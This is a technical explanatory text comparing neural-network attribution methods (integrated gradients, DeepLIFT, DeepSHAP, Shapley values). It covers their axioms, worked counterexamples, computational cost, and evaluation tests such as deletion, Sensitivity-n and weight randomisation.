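Shapley values are computed using mixed inputs that can be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with half of its pixels taken from another. If the output falls on such an input, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar image. Critics raised this objection against tests that remove pixels, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that it also applies to integrated gradients, because the images along its path are blends of the input and the reference.

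Prakash and colleagues found evidence of this problem in DNA. Halfway between two sequences, a position might be half A and half G, which never occurred in the networks' training data. The output didn't change smoothly along the path, and sometimes moved further from its final value. This may explain why integrated gradients was sometimes worse than gradient×input at finding motifs. Using too few steps along the path wasn't the cause, since 10 and 20 steps gave nearly identical results.

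DeepLIFT never runs the network on mixed inputs. But this doesn't fully answer the objection when DeepLIFT is used to estimate SHAP values, because the network's outputs on mixed inputs define those values.

One reply is that some mixtures are much more realistic than others. Any letter-by-letter mixture of two DNA sequences is still a string of DNA letters, but a blend of them is not. Chen and colleagues suggest clustering could help with medical data, since a 74-year-old with another older man's blood pressure is more plausible than one with a child's. But references similar to the input leave less of the prediction to explain. Conditional SHAP values avoid unrealistic mixtures, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

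For images, Picard and colleagues found that replacing parts of an image in ways that removed more information generally made it less realistic. They measured realism by how close the altered image was to the nearest normal image in the network's internal representation. Even filling in the missing parts with an image-generating model didn't solve the problem.

One proposal is to generate a replacement image for each network by adjusting the image's pixels until the features in the network's last hidden layer are zero. This gave a better trade-off than the existing replacements. But if researchers used these images as references for DeepLIFT or SHAP, each network would have its own reference, so differences between two networks' scores could come from the references instead of the networks.

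## Integrated gradients and the axioms each method satisfies

With the reference fixed, integrated gradients offer another way to divide F(x) − F(x′) among the features. DeepLIFT compares two runs of the network, one on the reference and one on the input. Integrated gradients also use the inputs in between. On the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), the reference is at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The score of feature i is

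(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the line. Completeness follows from the chain rule for derivatives. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)·∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and each term of the sum integrates to one feature's score.

### Approximating the integral

In practice, software takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages the results:

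(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

The number of steps matters most when the gradient changes quickly. For 1 − e^(−5x), from the first section, the output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1:

| Steps | Score of x | Share of the actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.578 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.874 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.969 | 98% |
| 300 | 0.985 | 99% |

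A single step uses only the gradient at the input, so with a zero reference it gives gradient×input. The sums are all too low because the formula samples each interval at its far end, where this curve is flatter. Sampling the middle of each interval instead gives 0.991 with 20 steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more steps if they don't. A mismatch in integrated gradients usually means that there are too few steps, whereas in DeepLIFT it points to a missing rule.

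Expected gradients extend the method to a background set by averaging over references as well as over α:

score of i = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Sarpong and Commey credit this version to Erion and others. Each sample can pair a new random reference with a single random α, which avoids evaluating many points along the line for every reference. The scores add up to the output minus the average output on the background set, apart from sampling error. For ReLU(x) at x = 1 with references −1 and 1, the two integrals are 1 and 0, and their average of 0.5 matches DeepSHAP's score for this example.

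Sarpong and Commey give the same formula for a method called GradientSHAP and describe it as an estimator of Shapley values, but this is not true in general. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the only reference, the method's attributions converge to 0 and 1 as the number of samples grows, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each.

### When Rescale gives the same scores

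Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule agree exactly on a network with one layer of nonlinearities and a weighted sum as its output:

F(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ·f(zⱼ), where zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ.

The gradient is ∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·f′(zⱼ)·vⱼ. Since zⱼ is a weighted sum of the features, it moves at a constant rate as α goes from 0 to 1, from its reference value zⱼ⁰ to zⱼ⁰ + Δzⱼ. The average slope of the nonlinearity along the line is therefore

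∫₀¹ f′(zⱼ⁰ + αΔzⱼ) dα = [f(zⱼ⁰ + Δzⱼ) − f(zⱼ⁰)] / Δzⱼ.

This is the Rescale slope. Substituting it into the definition gives

score of i = Δxᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (Δf(zⱼ)/Δzⱼ) · vⱼ,

which is also DeepLIFT's score. The earlier network with two hidden ReLUs has this form, so integrated gradients also give it scores of 16 and 5. The derivation also justifies using the derivative when Δzⱼ is zero. In that case zⱼ stays constant along the line, and its average slope is simply f′(zⱼ).

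For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (3, 1), DeepSHAP's Rescale rule gives 0.75 and 0.25. These values are wrong as estimates of the Shapley values, which are 0.5 each, but because of the equality they match integrated gradients exactly.

In a deeper network, only the first layer's sums change at a constant rate along the straight path from the reference to the input. The inputs to later nonlinearities have already passed through earlier ones, so they may speed up, stop or reverse. Rescale uses only their values at the reference and the input. It also multiplies average slopes, whereas integrated gradients average the product of the slopes, and the two results can differ.

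The two methods still agree on a deep ReLU network if no unit switches on or off along the line from the reference to the input, because the network is then linear along that line. Sarpong and Commey add that the methods coincide in the limit of small differences from the reference. This is a weak connection, since both methods then reduce to the gradient times the difference.

### Two networks with the same function

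Sundararajan and colleagues show the disagreement with two small networks:

A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

These networks have the same output on every input. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1. If x₁ is less than 1, the sum inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

Take the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), between which the output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule gives:

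| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum inside the outer ReLU, on (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Sum inside the outer ReLU, on (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1 |
| Slope of the inner ReLU for x₁ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Slope of the inner ReLU for x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 3 · 1 · 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 · 2/3 · 1 = 2 |
| **Score of x₂** | 1 · 1 · (−1) · 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 · 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1 |

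Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so a completeness check would accept either.

The line for integrated gradients consists of the points (3α, α). The output stays at 0 until α = 1/2 and then rises as 2α − 1. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second, so its average is (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying by the inputs' differences from the reference, 3 and 1, gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

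Rescale goes wrong at Network B's outer ReLU. The sum inside it starts at 0, falls to −1/3 at α = 1/3, returns to 0 at α = 1/2, and ends at 1, so the unit is on only in the second half of the line. Rescale compares only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and gives the unit a slope of 1. It then multiplies this by the inner slope of 2/3, although the two ReLUs are on together only in that second half.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for finite differences. They express this as an inequality between ratios. For a single chain of units, though, the ratios in their formula cancel and the two sides are equal:

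(Δy/Δh) · (Δh/Δx) = Δy/Δx.

When several features feed the same unit, Δy/Δh reflects the changes in all of them, so the product no longer measures the effect of any one feature. With derivatives, the products summed over all routes always equal ∂F/∂x₁, whatever the hidden units are. With finite differences, however, the sum has no single value to match, because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Changing x₁ alone from 0 to 3 raises the output by 2 if x₂ is 0 but by 1 if x₂ is 1, which gives ratios of 2/3 and 1/3. Rescale's multiplier for x₁ is 1/2 in network A and 2/3 in network B.

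### Six axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. When an attribution looked wrong in a test, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the attribution method, the network or the unnatural inputs that the test created. Besides completeness, they use five requirements:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input differs from the reference in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.
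- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the function's value must get a score of zero.
- **Linearity.** If a third network outputs a weighted sum of two networks' outputs, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they must get equal scores.
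- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores.

The table applies these to a single reference, with exact integrals and exact Shapley values. Each "Yes" for DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP depends on the software having a complete rule for every operation.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
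|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient×input | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSHAP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

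The one-feature network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) accounts for all four failures of the gradient and gradient×input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero, so both methods assign x zero. The complete methods can't fail this way. They assign zero to every feature that equals its reference value, so when only one feature differs, it receives the whole change in output.

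Networks A and B show that Rescale violates implementation invariance. At (3, 1), RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but it also violates the axiom when the reference is (0, 1) and the input is (3, 0). Every term then raises the outer sum, so RevealCancel has only one group and gives the same scores as Rescale. The output rises from 0 to 2 in both networks, while the outer sum rises by 4 in network A and by 3 in network B, so the slopes are 1/2 and 2/3. The scores are 1.5 and 0.5 for A, but 4/3 and 2/3 for B.

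The dummy axiom fails for the same reason. In a network that outputs A − B, which is always zero, neither feature has any effect. With (0, 0) as the reference and (3, 1) as the input, Rescale still gives x₁ a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. With (0, 1) as the reference and (3, 0) as the input, RevealCancel gives them scores of 1/6 and −1/6.

For symmetry, combine the two networks with the features' roles reversed in the second:

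A(3x₁, 1 − x₂) + B(3x₂, 1 − x₁).

A and B are the same function, so swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the total unchanged. The output rises by 4 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each feature should get 2, but both DeepLIFT rules give x₁ about 2.17 and x₂ about 1.83. DeepSHAP also fails all of these tests, because it is identical to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule on networks of weighted sums and ReLUs with one reference.

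Sarpong and Commey rate DeepLIFT more favorably in a similar table. They list dummy and symmetry as unconditional properties, but the examples above show that these hold only when the network's wiring has the property, for instance when a feature has no connection to the output. In another table they list Rescale as implementation invariant, but networks A and B are a counterexample. They also don't list symmetry as a property of the gradient, although a function that is unchanged by swapping two features must have the same slope in both when their values are equal.

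The entries for gradients and integrated gradients assume that the gradient exists where the method needs it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every point on the line between them has x₁ = x₂, where the gradient does not exist. Software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 still returns scores. It gives 0 and 1 if the maximum is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and 1 and 0 if it is written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These scores violate both symmetry and implementation invariance. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives 0.5 each for either version.

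### Two methods that pass every test and still disagree

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all six axioms, yet they can give different scores. For the function x₁²x₂, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the average gradients along the straight line between them are 2/3 and 1/3, so integrated gradients give x₁ twice as much as x₂. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, since the output is zero unless both features take their input values. The scores differ because Shapley values depend only on the outputs for mixtures of input and reference values, while integrated gradients depend on how steeply the function rises in each feature between the reference and the input.

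Integrated gradients and Shapley values each violate a further axiom that the other satisfies. Integrated gradients violate consistency, one of the properties that Lundberg and Lee required of SHAP. The pair of networks used earlier to show that Rescale violates consistency also shows it for integrated gradients, because the two methods give the same scores on both networks. Shapley values violate proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the function depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (3, 1), proportionality requires scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

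People who regard both inputs to a minimum as necessary will prefer the Shapley values, while those who think three units of a quantity should get three times the credit of one unit will prefer integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results for the minimum "somewhat subjective".

### Should the wiring matter?

Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for requiring implementation invariance. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to the network's internal details. Second, a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from different random starting points could produce different weights that compute the same function. They see no reason for the explanation to depend on which of these weights training produced.

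One possible reply is that DeepLIFT users want to understand a particular network, including how it reaches its output. The best evidence for this view is the 2017 comparison by DeepLIFT's inventors. In it, RevealCancel did better than integrated gradients on both the minimum function and the simulated DNA because it separates the positive and negative terms at each unit.

But exact Shapley values also credit both inputs of the minimum, and they don't depend on how the network is wired. The improvement in this example came from averaging over the orders in which contributions are added. RevealCancel uses the wiring to approximate that average, so the accuracy of the approximation depends on how the network was built.

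An invariant method can also uncover faults in a particular architecture when they affect the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein or other target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores, although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically. Integrated gradients also showed that a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

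It therefore seems reasonable to require invariance of scores for input features, and to treat DeepLIFT's dependence on the wiring as an approximation error. The size of this error matters more than its existence. Two separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so the axiom rarely applies to them. The axiom matters more when someone rewrites one model, for example by replacing a built-in minimum with an equivalent formula, and the scores change although every prediction stays the same. This reasoning doesn't extend to scores for hidden units, because networks A and B have different hidden units.

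### The corrected uniqueness claims

The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind with certain properties. The argument starts from path methods, which accumulate gradients along some path from the reference to the input, not necessarily a straight one. All of them are complete, but different paths divide the total differently. For the function that networks A and B share, between (0, 0) and (3, 1):

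| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change x₁ first, then x₂ | 2 | −1 |
| Straight line | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Change x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, a claim they took from economists' work on sharing the costs of a project. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

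According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, later researchers found counterexamples to both claims. Shapley values are a simple counterexample to the first, as the 2017 paper itself mentions in a remark. They average over many paths, each of which changes one feature at a time, and satisfy all four axioms without being a path method. In the table, the average of the first and last rows is 1.5 and −0.5, which happens to match the straight line.

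The repaired version adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the function never falls as the features move from their reference values towards the input values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the network's kinks.

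The second claim leaves a gap because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and in the reference. A method could use the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, not change the scores. If the input and reference differ in every feature, rescaling can make every feature go from 0 in the reference to 1 in the input, so symmetry applies. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method of this kind that satisfies both axioms.

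Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give characterizations that don't assume a single path from the start. One combines completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Sundararajan and Najmi's earlier proof based on proportionality had drawn the same criticism as the 2017 argument. The corrected theorems strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but like SHAP's uniqueness theorem, they support the method only if the reader accepts their axioms. Someone who rejects proportionality, for example, has no reason to accept the characterization that uses it. The theorems also don't determine which reference to use.

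### Continuity and redundant features

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) argue that a small change in the input produces only a small change in DeepLIFT's scores, except near the point where a unit switches on or off. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the method as continuous without exception.

Neither statement is quite right. The proof by Sengupta and colleagues assumes that DeepLIFT's multipliers stay constant as long as no unit switches. But in the saturated network from the first section, the multiplier is 1/2 at (1, 1) and 1/3 at (2, 1), although the ReLU is off at both points. Their conclusion still holds because the multipliers change smoothly. It is weaker than necessary, since the Rescale slope of a ReLU normally changes continuously even as the unit switches.

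The exception is a ReLU whose input on the reference is exactly zero, where its slope changes. This caused the earlier jump in the scores for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) between (5, 4.99) and (5, 5.01). With (1, 0) as the reference instead of (0, 0), the scores barely change between these points, from 4 and −4.99 to about 3.96 and −4.96.

Integrated gradients equal Rescale on this network, so they have the same problem, although Sarpong and Commey list them as continuous too. Exact Shapley values with a fixed reference can't jump unless the model's output does, because they are averages of differences between outputs. With the zero reference, they change from 2.505 and −2.495 to 2.5 and −2.5.

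Sengupta and colleagues also require that if one feature becomes an exact copy of another, the scores approach those of a model in which the two are merged. They use a linear model with unequal weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, to prove that DeepLIFT violates this condition. If the model is 3x₁ + x₂, both features equal 1 and the reference is zero, DeepLIFT gives scores of 3 and 1, even though the features carry the same information.

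Integrated gradients and single-reference Shapley values also give 3 and 1, so this result isn't particular to DeepLIFT. The scores describe the model correctly, since it gives one copy three times the weight of the other. A user who wants features with the same information to get equal credit needs conditional SHAP values, which would be 2 each if both features average zero in the data.

Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one sensor channel in a dataset modelled on smartphone recordings of human activity. DeepLIFT gave the original 0.38 and the copy 0.36, integrated gradients gave 0.42 and 0.40, and SHAP gave 0.33 and 0.31. The researchers count splitting credit between duplicates as a failure and favour their own earlier method, MCIR, which merges duplicates by design. Their broader measurements of stability deserve little weight, because one table reports a negative drift for SHAP even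 though they define drift as an average distance, which can't be negative.

Splitting does little harm if the user knows which features are duplicates, because the user can add their scores. Under Rescale and integrated gradients, the sum for two identical features equals the score that a single merged feature would get. Shapley values lack this property. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) at (1, 1, 1), with a reference of zeros, all three methods give each feature 1/3. If we merge x₁ and x₂ into one feature with a weight of 2, Rescale and integrated gradients give it 2/3 and leave x₃ at 1/3. The Shapley values become 1/2 each, so merging the other two features raises x₃'s score from 1/3 to 1/2.

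## Computing cost and tests of accuracy

The axioms don't determine how much computation a method takes or how large its errors are on a trained network. Computation is easy to count, but accuracy is much harder to measure. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### Counting passes

Most of the computation goes into running the network forwards and backwards. For a single input with n features, the methods need these passes:

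| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient×input | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale, one reference | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, m steps, one reference | m | m |
| DeepSHAP, R references | R + 1 to 2R | R |
| Removing one feature at a time | n + 1 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP, K subsets, R references | K·R | 0 |
| Exact interventional SHAP values, R references | 2ⁿ·R | 0 |

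DeepSHAP needs R + 1 forward passes if the software runs the input only once, and 2R if it runs the input again alongside each reference, as Captum does. The number of passes in the first four rows doesn't depend on n. This is the main advantage of backpropagation on images, where methods that remove features can take hours to explain a single picture, according to Ancona and colleagues.

The table assumes a user wants to explain 1,000 inputs with 22 features each, using 100 references. It also assumes 100 steps for integrated gradients, 2,000 subsets for Kernel SHAP, and a computer that runs 100,000 forward or backward passes per second.

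| Method | Total passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| DeepLIFT, one reference | 3,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, one reference | 200,000 | 2 seconds |
| DeepSHAP, 100 references | 300,000 | 3 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 100 references | 20 million | 3 minutes |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 references | 200 million | 33 minutes |
| Exact SHAP values, 100 references | 420 billion | 49 days |

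With the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, integrated gradients with one reference would take 0.4 to 6 seconds. Expected gradients would take 2 seconds with one random point on the line between the input and each of the 100 references. DeepSHAP needs about as much computation as expected gradients, so speed is not a strong reason to choose between them. The time for exact values grows fastest, as eight more features would multiply it by 256, from 49 days to 34 years.

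Memory can be a tighter limit than time. A backward pass needs the values that the forward pass computed at every layer, whereas a method that only runs the network forwards can discard each layer's values after using them. If an image network computes a million values per input and stores each in 4 bytes, one copy takes 4 MB. When DeepSHAP processes 100 references in a single batch, with the input repeated alongside each one, it stores 200 copies, or 800 MB. A batch of 1,000 inputs with all their references would need 800 GB. To use less memory, the user can process a few references at a time and keep a running total of the scores. This takes the same number of passes, though small batches may use the hardware less efficiently. The steps of integrated gradients can be processed in the same way.

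### Run times and ablation results

In their 2022 paper on chains of models, Chen and colleagues timed G-DeepSHAP against Kernel SHAP, LIME and IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. They also ran a deletion (or "ablation") test, in which they replaced features with average values, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded the model's average output after each replacement. If the scores are good, replacing features with positive scores should quickly lower the output, and replacing those with negative scores should raise it.

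| What the chain predicts | Speed of G-DeepSHAP | Ablation results |
|---|---|---|
| The error of a model that predicts deaths | About 100 times as fast as all three | Best for negative scores, close to the best for positive ones |
| Whether a handwritten digit is a zero | About 10 times as fast as all three | Better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, about equal to IME |
| Whether a borrower will repay a loan | Several orders of magnitude faster than Kernel SHAP and IME, about 10 times as fast as LIME | Close to the best, and much better than LIME |

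Only the last two rows test DeepLIFT's rules, because the chain in the first row consists of decision trees and a loss function, with no neural network. In the digit chain, a convolutional network extracts features and a tree model classifies them. The loan chain includes a small neural network that produces a credit score.

The speed comparison depends on the settings. For the digits, Chen and colleagues let each black-box method draw 100,000 samples. Fewer samples would have made these methods faster but noisier. Kernel SHAP's maps resembled G-DeepSHAP's for some digits but not for others, possibly because a default setting in the software pushes small scores towards zero. The digit test was fairly small, with five images at a time and 20 repeats with new images, and replaced only the top 10% of positive or negative pixels. The loan test was larger, with 1,000 applicants and 100 references,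 and replaced the top five of 22 features.

These experiments indicate that G-DeepSHAP is fast and that its rankings are competitive. They don't measure its bias, because the researchers didn't compare its scores with exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Schwab and Karlen in which DeepSHAP was fast and did well in deletion tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. That study's method, CXPlain, explains inputs about as quickly, but the user must first train a second model to produce the explanations.

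### Why deletion tests can mislead

A deletion test can rank two methods differently depending on how many features it removes. Take the saturated network from the first section and add a third input:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.4·x₃.

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.4. With a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which are also the exact Shapley values. Gradient×input gives 0, 0 and 0.4, so it misses most of the output. Now set the features to zero in the order of each method's scores:

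| Features removed | Output, DeepLIFT's order | Output, gradient×input's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient×input looks better after one removal, because removing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still present, but DeepLIFT looks better after two. A test that stops early therefore favours methods that find features with a large effect on their own, and can penalise methods that correctly share credit among redundant features.

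Ancona and colleagues found the same reversal on a real handwritten zero. They ranked its pixels by integrated gradients and by occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in the output. Removing occlusion's top pixels changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals integrated gradients did better. The zero's empty centre, which got high scores from integrated gradients but not from occlusion, helps explain the difference. Occlusion may have scored it lower because many pixels there support the same conclusion, so each one matters little by itself.

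Test results also depend on which quantity the scores explain. In the test on the model that predicts deaths, Chen and colleagues compared scores for the prediction with scores for the prediction's error. Replacing the features scored as reducing the error most made the error rise much more than replacing the features with the most negative scores for the prediction. This doesn't make the prediction's scores wrong, since they explain the prediction and the test measured its error.

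Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores, so doubling all of a method's scores would violate completeness without changing its test result. Removing features can create inputs unlike the training data, and the choice of replacement value can change which method performs best, as discussed in the section on references.

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data and train a new network. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed features were informative. But this measures what a new network can learn, which may differ from what the original network used. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network relied on only one of them, a new network can learn to use the other and be just as accurate. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Sixt and colleagues point out that in a well-known study of this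 kind, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking, even though guided backpropagation ignores the network's later layers and integrated gradients don't.

### Sensitivity-n

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that uses the size of the scores as well as their order. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, their scores add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a reference of zeros. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

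No attribution can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. In the saturated two-input network at (1, 1), removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1.

The researchers therefore measured how close each method comes:

1. Choose an input and a group size n.
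2. Draw 100 random groups of n features.
3. For each group, add up the scores and record the change in output when the group is set to zero.
4. Calculate the correlation between the sums and the changes.
5. Average the correlation over about a thousand inputs, and repeat for group sizes from 1 to about 80% of the features.

The experiments compared gradient×input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and occlusion. They used handwritten digits with two architectures and four nonlinearities, small photographs with a simple convolutional network, ImageNet photographs with the large classifier Inception V3, and film reviews with a shallow network and an LSTM.

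Occlusion did best for the smallest groups, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. For larger groups, the researchers recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP, which better reflect the combined effect of several features. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and their maps were noisy. On film reviews with the shallow network, all the methods gave nearly the same scores and had almost perfect correlations, because the network was close to linear.

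DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results in most of the tests, which supports using DeepLIFT as a faster approximation. The exception was the LSTM, because the version of DeepLIFT tested lacked the product rule that gates require.

The test measures correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, so a method whose scores are all twice as large as they should be could still get a perfect correlation. The pixels in each group are chosen at random, without regard to which are neighbours, so a typical group is a scatter of zeroed pixels that never occurs in a photograph. The comparison did not include Shapley values, but they would probably do well, because Kernel SHAP's regression fits scores to this same kind of data.

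### Dependence on the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that most methods that modify the backward pass ignore a network's later layers because of how these methods handle negative numbers.

Several of the methods pass back only positive contributions. One common version of LRP, for example, divides a unit's relevance among the inputs that raised its sum, in proportion to how much each one raised it. The shares at each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. The table shows what happens if all the relevance starts at one unit or at the other:

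| Layers passed | Starting at the first unit | Starting at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two results are almost the same, so the starting vector hardly matters. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes the remaining difference in scale.

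Negative entries can prevent this. If each layer instead turns (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), then (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 1). These two vectors are at right angles and stay that way no matter how many layers follow.

To measure the effect on real networks, the researchers replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors and passed each down to the input. They calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They used 200 images for each of three networks: a small one with six layers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

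The vectors did not converge with DeepLIFT or the basic form of LRP, which equals gradient×input on ReLU networks. For the other methods, the similarity generally reached at least 0.99, although the vectors converged less on VGG-16 with one LRP variant that gives more weight to negative contributions. Even on the six-layer network, the LRP version that passes back only positive contributions had a median similarity above 0.999999.

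The researchers also checked whether the maps change with the class being explained. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a visual similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP version gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

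DeepLIFT passes because its rule for weighted sums keeps the sign of each weight, so positive contributions at one layer can become negative at the next, and vice versa. The researchers tested this explanation by building a version of DeepLIFT in which positive contributions affect only positive ones and negative contributions only negative ones. As they had predicted, this version converged like the failing methods. This is good evidence that DeepLIFT passes because it mixes signs, and not because of some other feature.

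People were slow to notice the problem partly because most images in the standard datasets show a single object. A map that ignores the class can still highlight that object and look reasonable. Such a map may be useful in some applications. One suggested use is for brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

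### What randomising weights can show

Adebayo and others introduced a simpler check in 2018, which is to randomise a trained network's weights, starting with the last layer, and see whether the explanations change. If randomising a layer changes the output but not the explanation, the method ignores that layer and can't be explaining the output faithfully. In tests by Sixt and colleagues, DeepLIFT's explanations changed, but the methods that failed kept producing similar ones even after convolutional layers were randomised.

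Passing the check shows only that the scores depend on the weights, not that they are correct. The plain gradient depends on every layer and still gives zero to both inputs of the saturated network. A method can also pass while using very little of the information in the later layers. Some researchers combine basic LRP in the last, fully connected layers with a version that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the combined method's maps change when the weights change. But Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers could only make regions of the map brighter or dimmer, not change which details it highlighted within them.

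Some similarity between maps is also harmless. With a black reference, DeepLIFT gives every black pixel in an image of a handwritten digit a score of zero, whatever the weights are. The maps of a trained network and a randomised one therefore share the same empty background, and a similarity index can be high even though the scores on the digit have changed. The index can also be misleadingly low when two maps differ only in sign. With some methods, randomising the last layer reversed the sign of the whole map, so the researchers also compared each map with its inverted version and used the higher similarity.

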